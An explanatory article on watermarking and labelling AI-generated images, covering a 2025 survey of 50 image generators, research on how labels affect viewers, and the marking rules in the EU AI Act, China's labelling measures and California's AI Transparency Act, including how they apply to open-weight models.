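Platforms can detect a mark only if the image generator added one. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 popular image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They had each one make a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and a picture of a PhD student. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read the providers' documentation.

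Of the 50 image generators studied, 19 (38%) put machine-readable marks in their images, though five of those 19 marked only some images. Nine of the 50 put a visible label on the picture, but five of those nine let users avoid it, for example by paying, which leaves four (8%) with a visible label that users couldn't switch off.

| Type of generator | Machine-readable mark | Visible label that users can't switch off |
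|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| App that uses another company's model through an API | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The count of machine-readable marks may be slightly low. Rijsbosch and colleagues could test for only two kinds of invisible watermark, so they would have missed one that the provider didn't document. The figures are also from before the EU's duty applied, and several of the companies have since promised to do more.

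The differences between the rows are more likely to last. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which make widely used open image models, supply watermarking software with some of them. But many apps built on their models produced pictures with no detectable watermark, as did the five most-downloaded image models that people could try directly on Hugging Face. Watermarks are lost between model and application much as licence clauses are, probably for similar reasons.

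### What viewers conclude

Labels seem to work on people who see them. According to the Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. A note that viewers must click to find, like YouTube's, presumably informs far fewer people.

Platforms that sell advertising have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet, because they earn more when people keep watching. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

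Patchy labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put fact-check warnings on some false headlines and found that people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. People may treat AI labels differently from fact-checks, but Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, has warned that inconsistent AI labels could have unexpected effects on trust.

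A missing label is weak evidence that something is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 1,000 videos in someone's feed are AI-made. If the platform labels a third of the AI-made videos, as TikTok did in March, 900 videos have no label and 200 of those are AI-made. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a video is AI-made only from 30% to 22%. If the platform labels two thirds, the chance is still about one in eight. It would be higher for a video made to deceive, because its maker has a reason to remove the mark.

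The consequences can be large. An unlabelled TikTok video with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his Cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein got more than 3 million views within days, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Fox News also treated a fake video about food stamps as genuine public outrage in an article it later removed.

### When marking became a legal duty

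Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Businesses and other professional users must visibly disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Nobody has to mark material published before August.

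A provider that fails to mark its output faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marking duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the substance of the user's material unchanged.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. It states that no single technique is good enough for most files, so signatories must use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Meta has signed the code, but its unsigned tag would not meet the metadata requirement by itself.

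By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI. Not signing is legal, but those companies have to show the authorities in some other way that their marks are adequate, and they can expect more questions.

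It is too early to judge how strictly the EU will enforce the duty. Poland's AI office became the first fully established national enforcement body when it started work on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The office can inspect companies, order them to withdraw a system and fine them. The technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

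China acted earlier and went further. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a label that people can perceive and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the material AI-made, or the platform detects other signs that it is, the platform must say that the material is possibly or probably synthetic. A provider may supply a file without the perceptible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

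California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. A provider must put a hidden disclosure in the file, offer users a visible one, and run a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

| | EU | China | California |
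|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule on removing marks | The code makes signatories forbid it in their terms | Nobody may remove them maliciously | Companies that license a generator must keep its marking function |
| Platforms must show marks | Not under Article 50 | Yes | From 2027 |

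From 2027, California will also require large platforms to tell users about any provenance data the platforms detect, and will forbid platforms from knowingly removing it (California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). All eight platforms in the Post's test removed such data. If the rule works, it could help viewers more than any improvement in the marks, because it applies to the companies that control what viewers see.

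### What a statute adds to a contract

A marking law binds a provider even if it hasn't agreed to anything. The authorities don't need to own a copyright or prove that they lost money, and those requirements are the main obstacles for a developer that sues over its terms. A large fine also gives a provider a better reason to comply than the developer's usual threat of closing an account.

These advantages mostly apply only to providers, however. Under the AI Act, an ordinary person who makes a picture for private purposes has no duty to keep its mark. IPTC (2026) explains that the EU's code addresses this by requiring signatories to forbid users from stripping metadata. The restriction therefore reaches users only as a term of service, which can't bind a stranger who finds the picture online and crops out the label. China's rule forbids anyone, including that stranger, to maliciously remove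 labels or supply tools for doing so.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) combines contract and statute. A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the marking function, and the licensee must then stop using the generator. Henderson and Lemley see the Act as an example of legislators taking private licences at face value. If nobody owns a copyright in the model, revoking the licence may withdraw a permission that the licensee never needed. But the order to stop using the generator improves on a private term, because it comes from the state and doesn't depend on whether a court would uphold the licence.

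The 96 hours begin only when the provider learns of the change, which weakens the rule. A provider that never checks its licensees' output may never learn of a change, and checking carefully risks losing paying customers. The penalty is also low. At $5,000 a day, a provider that let a licensee continue for 30 days past the deadline would owe $150,000, if a court treated each day as one violation. Only public officials can sue under the Act, so the person in an unlabelled deepfake can't use it to sue the provider.

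### Open-weight models

Both the EU and California have had trouble deciding whom to hold responsible when people run an open-weight image model at home and leave its provenance marks off the images.

The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, not to the models inside them. A company that publishes model weights without an app therefore has no direct duty to build in a mark, though it can choose to sign the code. Open-source apps are not exempt. Anyone who offers an image generator to the public must mark its output, even if the software is free and the model came from someone else.

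This puts the duty on the companies that were worst at marking in the 2025 survey, many of which are hard for regulators to reach. Rijsbosch and colleagues could locate providers in the EU for only three of 40 popular generators. The Act applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, but collecting a fine from a small app developer abroad is hard.

A watermark built into the model's weights would avoid some of these problems, because every app built on the model would inherit it. The first draft of the EU's code suggested that open-weight models should include such watermarks, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version is much weaker and encourages model developers to help the companies that build on their work. The weaker version is probably realistic, since researchers haven't yet found a text watermark of this kind that meets the EU's criteria, and further training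 could damage one.

The EU has stopped relying on labels for the worst uses. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that are intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that can foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. A label would do little for the person in the picture, because the image can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake.

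From 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly making available a generator that lacks the required disclosures. A site like Hugging Face is much easier to find than an anonymous developer, but the rule won't affect copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.
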